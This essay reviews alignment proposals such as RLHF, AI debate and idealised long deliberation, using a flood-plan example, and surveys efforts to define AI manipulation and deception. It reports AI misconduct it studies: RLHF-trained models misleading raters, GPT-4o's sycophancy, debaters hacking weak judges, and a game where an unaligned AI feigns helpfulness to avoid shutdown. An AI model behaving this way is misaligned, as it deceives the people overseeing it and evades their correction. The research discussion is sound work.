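# Debate and Long Deliberation as Stand-ins for Human Judges in AI Alignment

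## Why a human judge might need a stand-in

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people want. Nobody has managed to write down what people want as a list of rules, so developers often have a person rate an AI's outputs, then train the AI to produce the kind that rate highly. This method can only be as good as the person's judgement, and AI systems now produce a lot of work that no single person can judge well. Some researchers therefore want to replace the lone judge with a procedure. One option is a debate, in which two AIs argue in front of a judge. Another is a very long deliberation, in which the verdict is whatever people would conclude after, say, a thousand years of thought.

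Suppose a city on a river asks an AI for a flood-protection plan. The AI delivers 900 pages that propose new levees, pumping stations and a schedule for buying out properties on the lowest streets, with a computer model of the river to justify it all. One engineer at city hall has a week to judge whether the city should approve the plan.

### How human verdicts train an AI

The best-known technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) breaks it into three steps. First, developers start with a language model that can follow instructions. Next, people compare pairs of answers to the same request and mark which is better, and the developers use many of these comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts what people will prefer. Finally, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and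 training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

People compare answers because telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. But a comparison only shows which of two answers is better, and as Lambert points out, both can be wrong.

RLHF is now one of several parts of training. When a computer can check the result, as with a maths problem that has a known answer, developers can reward correctness directly, without human judges. AI models also do some of the comparing, though their share of it in the latest systems is not public. Neither method helps much with the flood plan, which has no known correct answer, so someone or something still has to judge it.

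*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes whether the work is correct, whether a human rater with limited time approves of it, and what score the reward model gives it. Training optimizes the score. A better reward model can fix a gap between the score and the rater's opinion, but even one that predicts that opinion perfectly will reproduce the rater's mistakes.

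*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) lists bias, missing expertise and limited capacity for thought among the reasons raters make mistakes. The engineer has all three problems. Nobody can check 900 pages in a week, the river model calls for hydrology that the engineer never studied, and the plan is so well written that it may bias the engineer in its favour. Raters are known to favour longer answers and answers that flatter them, and Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, warn that training on such preferences can make an AI more appealing without making it more accurate. Hiring a better engineer would only partly help. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) notes that even an expert would struggle to judge the full output of an autonomous AI agent directly, and Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case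 sketch based on debate*, expect the difficulty to spread if AI systems match or exceed people across a wide range of tasks.

Something like this happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks probably contributed. The company's checks missed the problem partly because they also relied on people's approval, and users in a small trial liked the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway, then began withdrawing it three days later.

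The laboratory evidence is less reliable. Wen and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to check a model's work from before and after RLHF, and reported that approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points while correctness barely changed. But Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll found serious faults in the code, which they describe in ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* In the reading-comprehension task, the software had cut the stories so short that roughly 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the reward model never saw the stories at all. The model could still learn to sound convincing when it lacked the information to answer correctly. When the critics repaired one version of the experiment and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the effect disappeared.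 They did not repeat the part with human raters, and they accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead. It remains unclear how much ordinary RLHF leads models to mislead people in practice.

### Letting a second AI object

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes helping the judge by having a second AI argue against the first. Both AIs see a question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, and both AIs are trained to win. After training, the AI can answer questions without a debate.

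Suppose one AI says the city should approve the flood plan and the other says it should not. The opponent argues that a serious flood will cut the power and stop the pumps. The defender replies that every pumping station has a diesel generator. The opponent points to a drawing on page 412 that shows the generators in the basements, below the water level the plan predicts. The engineer can open the drawing and compare the two numbers. If the defender has no reply, the opponent wins, and the engineer has read one page out of 900.

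A debate about a plan may examine only one of its many possible faults. Irving and colleagues answer that a strong opponent will choose its best line of attack, so if that fails, the others would probably have failed too. They support this with an analogy from complexity theory, in which a debate can settle much harder questions than its judge could check alone. With real people, the proposal depends on their claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," which is an empirical bet.

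*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) objects that methods like debate assume one person can clearly and correctly judge each small question where an argument stops, when some of those questions are themselves matters of judgement. For example, a judge can check the height of a generator in a drawing, but has to weigh more than the documents to decide whether the city should prepare for the worst flood in 200 years or the worst in 500.

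To test whether the opponent adds anything, researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge questions it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, treat this as a simulation of the supervision that RLHF provides. Experimenters assign the consultant's answer, which is commonly wrong half the time. A consultant defending the flood plan would answer the engineer's questions about the generators, but the engineer would have to think to ask where they are. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that many of the errors human judges made in consultancies arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence; in a debate, the opponent has a reason to reveal it.

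### What the right verdict would be

A debate produces a verdict, but its rules don't define what makes a verdict right. A verdict about the generators is right if it matches the facts. Deciding whether to approve the plan also means weighing safety against money and against the harm to people who would lose their houses to the levee, so it is much less obvious what the engineer's answer should match.

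One suggestion, in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, is to define the right answer as the one a person would give if they had been shown their biases, had access to all the world's knowledge, and could think for as long as they liked. Philosophers call this end point reflective equilibrium, though the article expresses doubt that it is well defined for actual humans. In *Assuming we’ve solved X, could we do Y*, Stuart Armstrong recounts a discussion with the AI researcher David Krueger about a similar idea, which defines human values by what people would answer after pondering specific questions for thousands of years.

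Krueger, replying to Armstrong, distinguished an idealised process, which can define "what we want", from a faster method that approximates it. Krueger calls the idealised process the trusted decision-making process. A plainer name is the reference process. Krueger's example was arbitrarily long deliberation, in which one person may think about a question for as long as they want. A stand-in should reach in seconds the same decision that the reference process would take billions of years to reach.

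The definition of a good decision and the method used to predict that decision can fail independently. Suppose the city defines a good plan as one its residents would approve after a thousand years of thought, and uses a debate to predict their verdict. The debate might predict it perfectly, but the residents might by then have become people whose opinions nobody today would want to follow. Or their verdict might be exactly what the city should want, but a more persuasive debater might win the debate with a wrong prediction.

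Krueger saw no way to test the approximation on the questions that matter most, because nobody has the slow verdict to compare it with. The naive option is to test it on questions that the reference process can settle quickly and hope the results carry over. Krueger also imagined two copies of himself, one deciding with AI helpers and the other without, who reach different decisions. He was more inclined to trust the unaided copy, because the helpers might have had an undesirable influence. That reaction is natural, but the point of using helpers was to catch what unaided people miss, and the disagreement alone doesn't show whether the helpers informed the decision or distorted it.

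### Helping, replacing and defining

Debate can help a human judge, as when an engineer reads a debate and then decides. It can also replace the human during training, when a developer wants verdicts on a hundred thousand plans and has no engineers to spare. Irving and colleagues planned to replace the human in part, with a reward model that learns from human verdicts and judges most debates. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, replaced the human judge entirely with a weaker AI. One copy of a model solved maths problems while another, the critic, attacked the solutions and earned whatever share of the judge's votes the solver lost. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also evaluates debate mainly as a way to assign rewards rather than to help a person judge.

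Another role for a stand-in is to define the right verdict, and long deliberation usually fills it. The right verdict is then whatever the deliberation concludes, with no further standard for it to match.

Mistakes have different consequences in each case. When a helper misleads the engineer, the engineer may still notice and overrule it. When a replacement judge has a weakness, training exposes it over and over, and the AI can learn to win by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right, which researchers call judge hacking. In early trials by Kenton and colleagues, critics without a word limit wrote longer and longer attacks and soon won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. When the defining process goes wrong, nothing can overrule it, because its verdict is correct by definition, even if somebody tricks the deliberating residents in year 600. So an experiment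 in which debate helps people answer questions is decent evidence about the helping job, weaker evidence about training, and hardly any evidence about whether a thousand years of thought would lead to good conclusions.

### Deception and manipulation

Trickery threatens all three jobs, and it comes in two forms. One is deception, which means causing someone to believe something false. A debater deceives the engineer, for example, by saying that the generators are on high ground when they are in the basement. Deception need not be intentional. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* observes that an AI that learned from human ratings might have no notion of truth apart from what people call the best answer.

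Manipulation is harder to define. A working definition is changing someone's beliefs, values or choices in a way they would not endorse, which a manipulator can do using only true statements. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) raises this worry about debate, where the framing of truthful evidence can shape how a judge interprets it. For example, a debater could tell the engineer that a certain flood has a 1-in-200 chance of arriving in any given year, or that the chance over thirty years is about one in seven. If the years are independent, these are the same fact, but the second version sounds like a stronger reason to build levees. It is hard to say whether either version is manipulative.

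Researchers do not agree on a test for manipulation. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) defines manipulation as covertly undermining a person's decision-making, and persuasion as appealing openly to conscious deliberation. It concludes that current frameworks cannot reliably distinguish the two in AI agents. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) treats manipulation as a kind of persuasion and contrasts it with rational persuasion, which succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's scrutiny. The working definition is also flawed, because it depends on what the engineer "would endorse", presumably after some thought, and a manipulator could influence that thinking too.

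The city would be relying on a procedure for decisions about its levees, and that procedure has to withstand something nobody has fully defined. Before it could trust the verdict, the city would need written rules on who deliberates, what they may read, what the AIs may say to them and what the judge rewards.

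## Whether the procedure can be specified before manipulation is defined

The city's rules must keep the AIs from manipulating the people whose verdict counts. Stuart Armstrong and David Krueger argued in 2018 and 2019, without ever fully agreeing, about whether researchers can leave "manipulate" undefined, trust that someone will define it later, and study whether debate works in the meantime.

### What an assumption can hide

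The argument began at an informal AI safety meeting, where Krueger wanted to discuss how to test debate experimentally. Checking whether a debate delivers what people value requires some account of what they value, so Krueger proposed assuming one, the verdict of a very long reflection, and moving on.

Armstrong, in *Assuming we’ve solved X, could we do Y*, compared this to a conversation in 1933, just after the physicist Leó Szilárd had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Someone asks whether we could build a bomb, assuming we've solved chain reactions. If "solved" means having detailed plans that a rich industrial country could carry out, the answer is trivially yes. If it means only that some collection of matter can sustain a chain reaction, the assumption is almost useless, because all the details remain to be worked out.

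Long reflection has the same ambiguity. Someone could trick or pressure the city's residents during their thousand years of thought, so the outcome depends heavily on the circumstances. If the definition leaves out coercion and trickery, Krueger's assumption does not help, because researchers still have to work out what trickery is before they can tell whether a debate is free of it. If the definition includes a full account of trickery, developers can copy that account into the rules of the debate, which solves much of the practical problem. In Armstrong's extreme case, the definition is computer code that already resolves the contradictions in people's values and settles what counts as an agent, so the only remaining question is whether the AI can run it.

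This dilemma is slightly too simple, because a definition can exclude trickery without defining it. The city could specify one resident, alone in a locked house with a large library, no AI, and nobody there to trick them. Krueger's arbitrarily long deliberation fits this description fairly well. But someone has to choose the books, and a person alone for a thousand years may go wrong even if nobody tricks them.

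Armstrong's remedy was to state assumptions exactly. For example, researchers could assume they have an algorithm, A, that would take ten years to compute what humans would decide after a thousand years of debate. They could then ask whether anything can approximate A's output in a reasonable time, and separately whether such a decision is a good definition of human values. Separating the questions helps whoever builds the approximation, because they needn't worry about manipulation. If a demagogue would fool the people in that debate, a good approximation should reproduce their mistake. But manipulation is still a problem for whoever decides whether A is worth approximating.

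Researchers without such an algorithm can make weaker assumptions. Most people's values rule out the extinction of all intelligent life, so researchers could ask whether debate would lead to that. They could also assume that telling people informative truths is compatible with their values, and check whether a debating AI does so. Such tests could provide strong evidence against debate, but only weak evidence for it.

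### Krueger's reply

Krueger replied that the definition of human values was mostly beside the point, because one can ask how faithfully a debate reproduces the reference process's decisions without asking how good those decisions are. Armstrong agreed that separating the definition from the approximation was useful, but added that "they can’t be fully disentangled… yet."

As Krueger remembered the discussion, Armstrong doubted that anyone could specify arbitrarily long deliberation so that it dealt properly with deception and manipulation, since an AI might influence the deliberation. Krueger didn't see why this couldn't be done, and thought it reasonable, within the bounds of a discussion, to assume "there is a non-terrible way (in principle)" to specify such things.

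The assumption seems fair for planning an experiment. A researcher can choose a reference process that takes an afternoon and check whether a debate reaches the same verdict, without needing a theory of manipulation, though the result may not carry over to questions that take longer to settle. The assumption is much less useful for the city, because its lawyers can't write a rule requiring the AIs to obey whatever definition of manipulation exists in principle.

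Another participant in the exchange suggested that if a person's philosophical judgement depends on a mental state that changes as they think and that nobody, including the person, can inspect, developers may be unable to train an AI to imitate even one step of the person's thinking. Krueger conceded that a fast procedure would have to split the work into parts, which might not suit every problem, but maintained that a human with unlimited time could always ignore the AI advisers and decide unaided. So the choice of reference process can affect whether anything can approximate it, even without manipulation.

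### Armstrong's argument about explanation

Armstrong argued at greater length in 2019 that there may be no way to specify manipulation that would let researchers separate the two questions. He first argues that an AI might manipulate people because it needs them to do something or because its goal includes their states of mind. Any friendly AI's goal would include people's states of mind, because it would aim for people to be happy rather than miserable. Armstrong therefore expects most AIs, friendly or not, to have a reason to manipulate.

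That is right about influence but hasty about manipulation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023), which Krueger co-wrote, gives the example of an AI that picks the order of maths exercises to help students learn. The AI has an incentive to change what students believe, and it would be useless without one.

Armstrong then imagines an AI with every desirable quality that wants to tell a less intelligent human something important. It will simplify by omitting irrelevant details and some arguably relevant ones, emphasising whatever helps the listener understand, and playing down whatever would only confuse them. A smart manipulator does all of this too. Any two-page summary of the 900-page flood plan has to leave out most of it, whether or not the summary is honest.

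But manipulation can still be defined even if honest AIs also leave out details. What matters is which details the AI leaves out. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for deception by AI agents, counts silence as concealment only if the AI knew the fact, the fact was material, and leaving it out would give the user a false understanding. It doesn't count brevity alone as misleading. By this rule, a summary would conceal something if it omitted the generators in the basements, but not if it omitted the colour of the pumps.

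The difficulty is deciding what counts as "material". Suppose the new levees would make floods slightly worse in a village downstream. Whether the summary has to mention this depends on how much the city cares about the village, or ought to. Armstrong's comparison shows that telling explanation from manipulation can require a judgement about what matters, though it doesn't show that the two are the same.

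Armstrong is right that requiring the AI to be truthful doesn't solve this. An AI that controls the order of the facts can manipulate people even while telling them the whole truth. In a simple example from Carroll and colleagues, someone who doesn't want you to board a plane can tell you about real, recent plane crashes. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* also describes earlier large experiments in which an AI's messages were persuasive mainly because they were rich in facts, rather than because they were tailored to the listener.

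For Armstrong, the only remaining difference seems to be whether the listener ends up understanding the situation better. But understanding is hard to measure, and an AI rewarded for improving it aims at particular states of mind. Armstrong calls this rewarding the AI for manipulating us.

One commenter asked whether a teacher who wants students to understand something is manipulating them, and added that teachers seem to measure understanding well enough. Armstrong answered that some religious groups regard secular schooling as indoctrination, so people have to use some of their values to judge. This shows that people with different values will disagree about which teaching is manipulative, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that the commenter questioned, that aiming at someone's understanding is manipulation. If it were, every good explanation would be manipulative, and there would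 be no reason to ban manipulation.

Krueger objected to the same step for a different reason, arguing that better understanding doesn't rule out manipulation. Krueger's example was a choice between two gambles, but the same problem can arise with floods. Suppose the engineer thinks levees would prevent $200 million of damage and buyouts $100 million, when the true figures are about $67 million and $50 million. The engineer greatly overestimates both but ranks them correctly, and chooses levees. An AI then provides excellent evidence about the levees and none about the buyouts. The engineer correctly lowers the estimate for levees to $67 million, still believes buyouts would prevent $100 million, and switches to buyouts. Everything the AI said was true and the engineer's beliefs are more accurate than before, yet the city is $17 million worse off. Krueger would call this manipulation if the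 AI did it on purpose.

The example also strengthens Armstrong's point about measurement. An exam on the value of each option would show that the engineer had learned something, but an exam on which option is better would show the opposite.

The commenter who brought up the teacher also suggested defining explanation instead of manipulation, much as a security engineer might list the programs that are allowed to run rather than all those that aren't. For example, an AI might tell people the facts that would be most valuable for them to know. Krueger replied that a true and informative statement might do nothing but make someone sadder, and so fail this test without seeming manipulative. Armstrong thought someone could define explanation, but was not confident that anyone could define it in a way that excludes manipulation.

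Krueger replied that Armstrong had shown only that naive definitions fail, and that it is much harder to show that no definition exists. Krueger thought it plausible that a specification existed, but also plausible that none did, that it was too complex to grasp, or that people use "manipulation" for several conflicting ideas. Armstrong had said only that specifying manipulation "might not be possible", so by this stage their positions were fairly close.

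### Two partial remedies

Armstrong thought developers could still ban particular practices, because extreme manipulation differs from explanation even without a sharp boundary between them. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark for manipulation in conversations, shows what a list of banned practices might look like, with rules for recognising 15 strategies. One is false urgency, in which an AI uses phrases such as "must act immediately" to deny people time to reflect. Another is doubling down, in which it defends an erroneous conclusion after the user has pointed out the error.

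Such a list would be useful, but applying it takes judgement. Sometimes the river really is rising and the city must act immediately. And to tell whether a debater is doubling down on an error, the judge has to know it is an error, which may be what the debate is about.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, in which Google's Gemini 3 Pro argued for one side of questions about public policy, finance and health. Researchers told the model to use manipulative techniques in one condition and gave it only a hidden goal in another. How often it used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how successful it was at changing people's beliefs or behaviour. This suggests that a count of banned techniques is a poor measure of how much an AI has influenced a judge. It doesn't show that the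 techniques are harmless, because the experiments also counted changes due to honest persuasion.

A capable AI might also find methods that nobody would think to ban. In *New circumstances, new values?*, Armstrong (2017) asked what happens if a pleasant ten-minute conversation and brainwashing turn out to be the same thing. People see nothing wrong with a short, friendly chat because no human can rewrite most people's goals in ten minutes of talk. That approval may depend on a limit of human speakers that an AI doesn't have.

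The other remedy is to give the AI values close to ours, so that it has less need to manipulate us. Armstrong thought that this, together with bans and perhaps some physical constraints, might make an AI very unlikely to manipulate people much. He may be right, but this is of limited help here. The city wants a debate because it can't tell whether to trust the AI's plan, and it would have much less need for one if it knew that the AI had nearly the right values.

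### Attempts to define deception

Researchers also disagree about how to define deception, although it ought to be easier to define than manipulation because it involves a false belief. *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* (2016), which surveys definitions in formal logic, rejects two of one research group's four definitions of deception because they don't require the deception to succeed. A later definition that improves on those four has no condition about intent.

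AI researchers also disagree about intent. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) requires a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the AI considers false. This excludes an AI that has learned to say whatever human raters like and has no opinion about what is true. *AI Deception* (2025) doesn't require intent and counts any behaviour that gives someone a false belief that leads them to act in a way that benefits the AI. This definition covers the AI that pleases its raters, but it also covers honest mistakes that happen to benefit the AI, and it leaves out misleading statements that don't.

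*AgentDecept* also doesn't require intent, but it excuses an AI that relied on a faulty tool it had no reason to doubt. That seems sensible, though someone then has to find out what the AI had reason to doubt. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) defines deception as manipulating someone by giving them false beliefs. In practice it also covers unstrategic errors, such as made-up facts, partly because experimenters often can't tell whether a falsehood was strategic. It acknowledges that the definition has shortcomings.

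Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, offer a mathematical definition that mentions neither beliefs nor intentions. Their main example is a game between an AI and a human. The AI is aligned (V = 1) or unaligned (V = −1) with equal probability, and only the AI knows which. It chooses whether to help the human (S = 1) or not (S = −1). The human sees this choice and either leaves the AI running (T = 1) or shuts it down (T = −1). The payoffs are:

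AI's payoff = V × S + 10 × T

Human's payoff = V × T

The human wants to keep an aligned AI and shut down an unaligned one. An unaligned AI gets −1 for helping and 1 for refusing, plus 10 if it stays on or −10 if it is shut down. If the human shuts down any AI that refuses to help, an unaligned AI gets −1 + 10 = 9 by helping and 1 − 10 = −9 by refusing. Both kinds of AI therefore help, so the human can't tell which kind it is from its behavior and leaves it on.

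In Ward and colleagues' definition, an AI that is playing its best strategy has an incentive to deceive the human about V when three conditions hold:

- The human would have decided differently if the AI had played some worse strategy.
- The AI could not influence the decision in this way if the human could see V directly.
- A human who could see V would decide differently from one who can't.

All three hold in the shutdown game. A human who could see V would shut down every unaligned AI, but the actual human shuts down none. Ward and colleagues also prove that if the AI affects the human's payoff only through the human's decision, the human does best when the AI's strategy is truthful, meaning that it leads the human to act as if they had seen V.

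The definition is very broad. In another example, developers reward an AI for accurate predictions about whether a diamond is in a vault, and it reports the location in coordinates too precise for the human to understand. This counts as an incentive to deceive, although the report is accurate and the confusion is a side effect. A case in which an AI withholds an intelligence report that it has not read also counts. Most people wouldn't call either case deception. Ward and colleagues regard the breadth as both a strength and a weakness, because a guarantee against deception in this sense would rule out a lot. It would also forbid an accurate river model that no engineer could follow, even though the city might want one.

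The definition is also too narrow for debate. The human in these games always responds optimally to the AI's strategy, so the wording and order of true statements make no difference. Such a human would respond the same way whether a debater gave the flood risk per year or over thirty years, but a real engineer might not. A modeller could write the engineer's weakness into the game, as Ward and colleagues did with the unreadable coordinates, but would first have to know what it was. True evidence made Krueger's engineer worse off, but this does not contradict the theorem, because that engineer started with badly wrong estimates and received evidence about only one option.

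### Attempts to define manipulation

Manipulation doesn't require a false belief, so it has to be defined by something else. Carroll and colleagues find four elements in existing definitions: an incentive to change people, intent, covertness and harm. The cases below show that none of these works as a definition on its own. The cases of the tutor, the copied text and the organ donors come from their paper.

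| If the only requirement is | Innocent case that counts | Troubling case that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | An AI tutor that developers reward for how much students learn | An AI that copies manipulative text from its training data, though its objective doesn't reward manipulation |
| Intent | An AI that plans a clear explanation | A flattering style that training produced without any planning by the AI |
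| Covertness | Good advice from an AI whose workings the engineer doesn't understand | A debater that openly plays on the engineer's guilt about past floods |
| Harm | Honest advice that turns out badly | A default on a form that makes people organ donors without much thought |

Combining several criteria gives a better definition of manipulation, but still not an adequate one. Carroll and colleagues consider defining it as covert, harmful behaviour that the AI has an incentive to perform. An AI acting at random during training could meet this definition once by accident. Adding intent would exclude that case, but requires a way to measure it. One proposal counts an action as intended if the AI had alternatives and the action was at least as good as any of them, judged by the AI's own goals and model of the world, but neither can be read directly from a language model.

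Many definitions of manipulation include covertness, and Carroll and colleagues think it is probably necessary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a common version, in which manipulation means influencing people to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. But "full" sets a very high standard, since few patients fully understand why their doctor's advice persuades them. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) also warns against tying manipulation too closely to covertness, although it expects more covertness to produce more manipulation on average.

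To judge whether an AI has harmed someone, we need to know how they would have been without it. If we compare them with their earlier self, any change of mind counts as harm, even one caused by reading a newspaper. If we compare them with how they would be in a world without the AI, someone has to describe that world. There, the engineer might have read the documents alone or listened to a contractor who sells levees.

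Causal diagrams avoid some of these problems. A researcher draws arrows from the AI's action to the things it affects, ending at the AI's reward. The AI has an incentive to control anything on a path to the reward. *reward hacking from a causal perspective* applies this test to debate and similar methods, which give a human judge a helper. The helper may make the judge harder to fool, but the path from the AI's behaviour to its reward still passes through the judge's preferences, so the incentive to deceive or manipulate remains. This is a useful warning to anyone who thinks an opponent removes the problem. But the judge's opinion decides who wins every debate, so the path passes through the judge even in honest ones, and the city can't use the diagram to work out which arguments to forbid.

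*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) studies what an AI should optimize when it can change people's preferences. It compares eight formal answers and finds that each either tends to cause influence people wouldn't want or makes the AI too cautious. These results are not encouraging, though they don't rule out a better answer. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) reported that there was no consensus definition of manipulation and no reliable tool for measuring it.

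### Byrnes's doubts about the concept

The problem may lie in the concept of manipulation itself. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) looked for a definition of manipulation precise enough to build into a very capable AI and concluded that there probably isn't a useful one.

Byrnes thinks the everyday idea of manipulation depends on a mistaken picture of free will. Suppose Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does, and Ahmed presses it. People trace the action back to Bob's will instead of Ahmed's, and say that Bob manipulated Ahmed. This works as long as they treat a person's will as uncaused, but people's wishes have causes, such as their biology and surroundings. The better an AI can predict how those causes shape someone's wishes, the less sense it makes to ask which wishes are really that person's own. Byrnes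 adds that the word partly expresses disapproval, since people tend to call influence they like "counsel" and influence they dislike "manipulation".

One commenter objected that deception can be explained without this picture. A speaker says false or partial things, the listener predictably forms false beliefs, and the listener then acts on them in a way that suits the speaker. This account seems right, but it doesn't cover an AI that changes what people want while leaving their beliefs accurate. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argued that any general intelligence has to split problems into parts, and that the processes working on those parts mustn't overwrite one another's goals. If so, capable minds may find a natural standard of non-manipulation for themselves. Wentworth admitted that this argument doesn't identify the standard.

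Byrnes considers several definitions and finds problems with each. One compares what people want after talking to the AI with what they would have wanted if it had done nothing. Max Harms, who proposed this as a stopgap, accepts that it would discourage the AI even from talking about the history of philosophy. Another requires that the AI not care what people end up wanting. Byrnes likes this better, but doubts that an AI could explain something new and difficult without caring whether people understood it, and beliefs and desires are hard to separate. This is Armstrong's problem again, except that here the AI has to aim at people's understanding, which was a fault in Armstrong's case.

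Abram Demski, also an alignment researcher, suggested replacing "manipulation" with "legitimacy". Many people don't want to try heroin even though they expect they would enjoy it and want more, because they don't trust that way of changing their minds. An AI could avoid changes that people regard as illegitimate in this sense. Legitimacy describes the worry better, but Demski concedes that what makes a change legitimate is still a big question.

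Another commenter thought the problem unsolvable in extreme cases but manageable in practice, because people can judge what counts as manipulation. Byrnes fears that an AI could gradually shift those judgements. But Byrnes is looking for a goal to build into a future AI that resembles a human brain, and declines to comment on language models. The city's task is easier in one respect, because it can rewrite its rules when it notices that they have failed.

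Byrnes thinks another definition is worth considering, and it returns to Krueger's assumption. Under this definition, an AI gives counsel when it pushes people towards what they would conclude with unlimited time and good circumstances for reflection, and manipulates them when it pushes them away from it. If "good circumstances" means circumstances without manipulation, the definition is circular. The locked house avoids the circularity, because the city can describe the walls and the library without using the word "manipulation". But the definition would still count an AI's lie to the engineer about the generators as counsel if the lie happened to move the engineer towards the solitary resident's conclusion. Byrnes also asks whether such reflection has a well-defined result, and what to do if a person with infinite time would go crazy.

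## Ways to write down a long deliberation

To give an AI the goal of doing whatever the resident of the locked house would conclude, developers need more than an ordinary English description of the house and its library. They have to specify exactly who the resident is, what happens in the house, and how the conclusion becomes an instruction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "indirect normativity" for this kind of goal, in which the AI does whatever a specified process of reflection would conclude. Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of debate, has proposed three such processes, and Tamsin Leake of the research organisation Orthogonal has proposed another.

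### A mind, a computer and a number

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) offered what he believed was the first precise goal that an AI could pursue without obviously terrible consequences. He did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI.

The definition starts with data about a real person, such as brain scans, and picks out the simplest computer program that would reproduce the data. This program is called H. Finding H by trying every possible program would take far too long, but the definition only has to identify it, just as "the tallest person who ever lived" identifies someone nobody can find. If the method works, H behaves as the person would, even in situations the data don't cover.

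In the hypothetical, H sits at a terminal connected to T, a computer with unlimited memory and time. T is much easier to define than H, since the standard mathematical model of a computer would do. Christiano expected H to begin by building a pleasant place to work and finding some company, either by copying minds or by simulating whole worlds like Earth. This community could then take as long as it liked to decide what the AI should do. At the end, the process produces one number between 0 and 1:

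U = the number that H and T eventually produce

The AI's goal is to make U as high as possible.

Although U comes from a fixed calculation, the AI can try to raise it, but only because the calculation may include the AI. Suppose H is the city's engineer, whose simulated community decides after ten thousand years that the AI should protect the city without flooding anyone else. The community writes a program that simulates the real city, including the AI, and outputs 0.9 if the AI does this and 0.1 if it doesn't. The simulated AI runs the same code as the real one, so it makes the same choice. A real AI that understands this will protect the city without flooding anyone else, because if it didn't, its simulated copy wouldn't either, and U would be 0.1.

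The AI can know something about the result without running the calculation. Nobody could count the prime numbers below 10^1000, but mathematicians know that about one in every 2,300 numbers in that range is prime. The AI might likewise work out that torturing people would make U low, without knowing much else about U.

The formula leaves almost all of the ethics to H. *extrapolating values without outsourcing* objects that Christiano had formalized how to hand the problem to simulated people, not how to solve it. It proposes that neuroscientists find out how people make decisions, then improve that procedure by its own standards and give the AI the result. But the improvement step needs a theory that nobody has. Christiano defended outsourcing in *formalizing value extrapolation* (2012) by arguing that people facing a possible catastrophe should concentrate on avoiding death and leave the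 philosophy to someone with more time. That seems reasonable if H is capable of doing the philosophy, but one reader pointed out that a village fool would not be.

H might also be clever and still fail the city. If people's true values are partly selfish, the simulated engineer may conclude that the AI should serve the simulated engineer, and the real one gets nothing. Christiano noticed a related problem. Anyone who finds an infinitely powerful computer on their desk will soon realise that their situation is hypothetical, and may then change their mind about how much hypothetical people matter.

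The process also has a technical gap, since it may never produce a number if H starts a program that never finishes. T could stop any program after, say, a million years, but Christiano wanted H to be able to run programs of any length, and no ordinary computer can tell in every case whether a program will finish. One reader suggested keeping a time limit and giving T an instruction that reveals in a single step whether a program will finish, which is possible because T is imaginary. This would make U somewhat harder for the AI to reason about.

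### Whether the AI could influence the people in its goal

An AI with this goal could raise U by doing what the hypothetical people want, or it could try to get them to want something easy.

The real AI cannot communicate directly with the hypothetical people, but they may simulate it to find out what it would do, and they would then see and react to its behaviour. A reader who raised this in the discussion of *formalizing value extrapolation* thought it a strong argument against indirect normativity, whatever the deliberation is supposed to produce.

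Another reader answered that the people inside should take no input from the AI before writing down their conclusion. A careful community would refuse to run any untested superintelligence, so it needs no special rule for this one. The first reader accepted the point. U still has to depend on the AI somewhere, or the AI would have no way to raise it. The answer therefore relies on letting the AI affect the value of U but not its definition, as teachers let students affect their marks but not the marking scheme. The community has to finish defining U before it looks at the AI's work.

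The definitions of H and T don't enforce that order. Another participant expected the community to relax the rule as it learned more, perhaps by partly simulating the AI to compare its behaviour under different schemes. That could be sensible, since teachers revise marking schemes after seeing some of the papers. But it means the protection comes from the good sense of the people inside, and the definitions only give them the chance to use it.

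The same discussion also describes the arrangement as a trade. The AI can act in our world but cares only about U. The people who determine U care about our world but can't act in it, so each side has something the other wants. A fair trade would be good for both, but a party to a trade can also make threats. *an argument against indirect normativity* reports an objection based on "basilisks", which are arguments that merely thinking about a powerful AI can give it a reason to blackmail you. The post doesn't spell the argument out because its forum had banned the topic, but Christiano agreed that it was serious.

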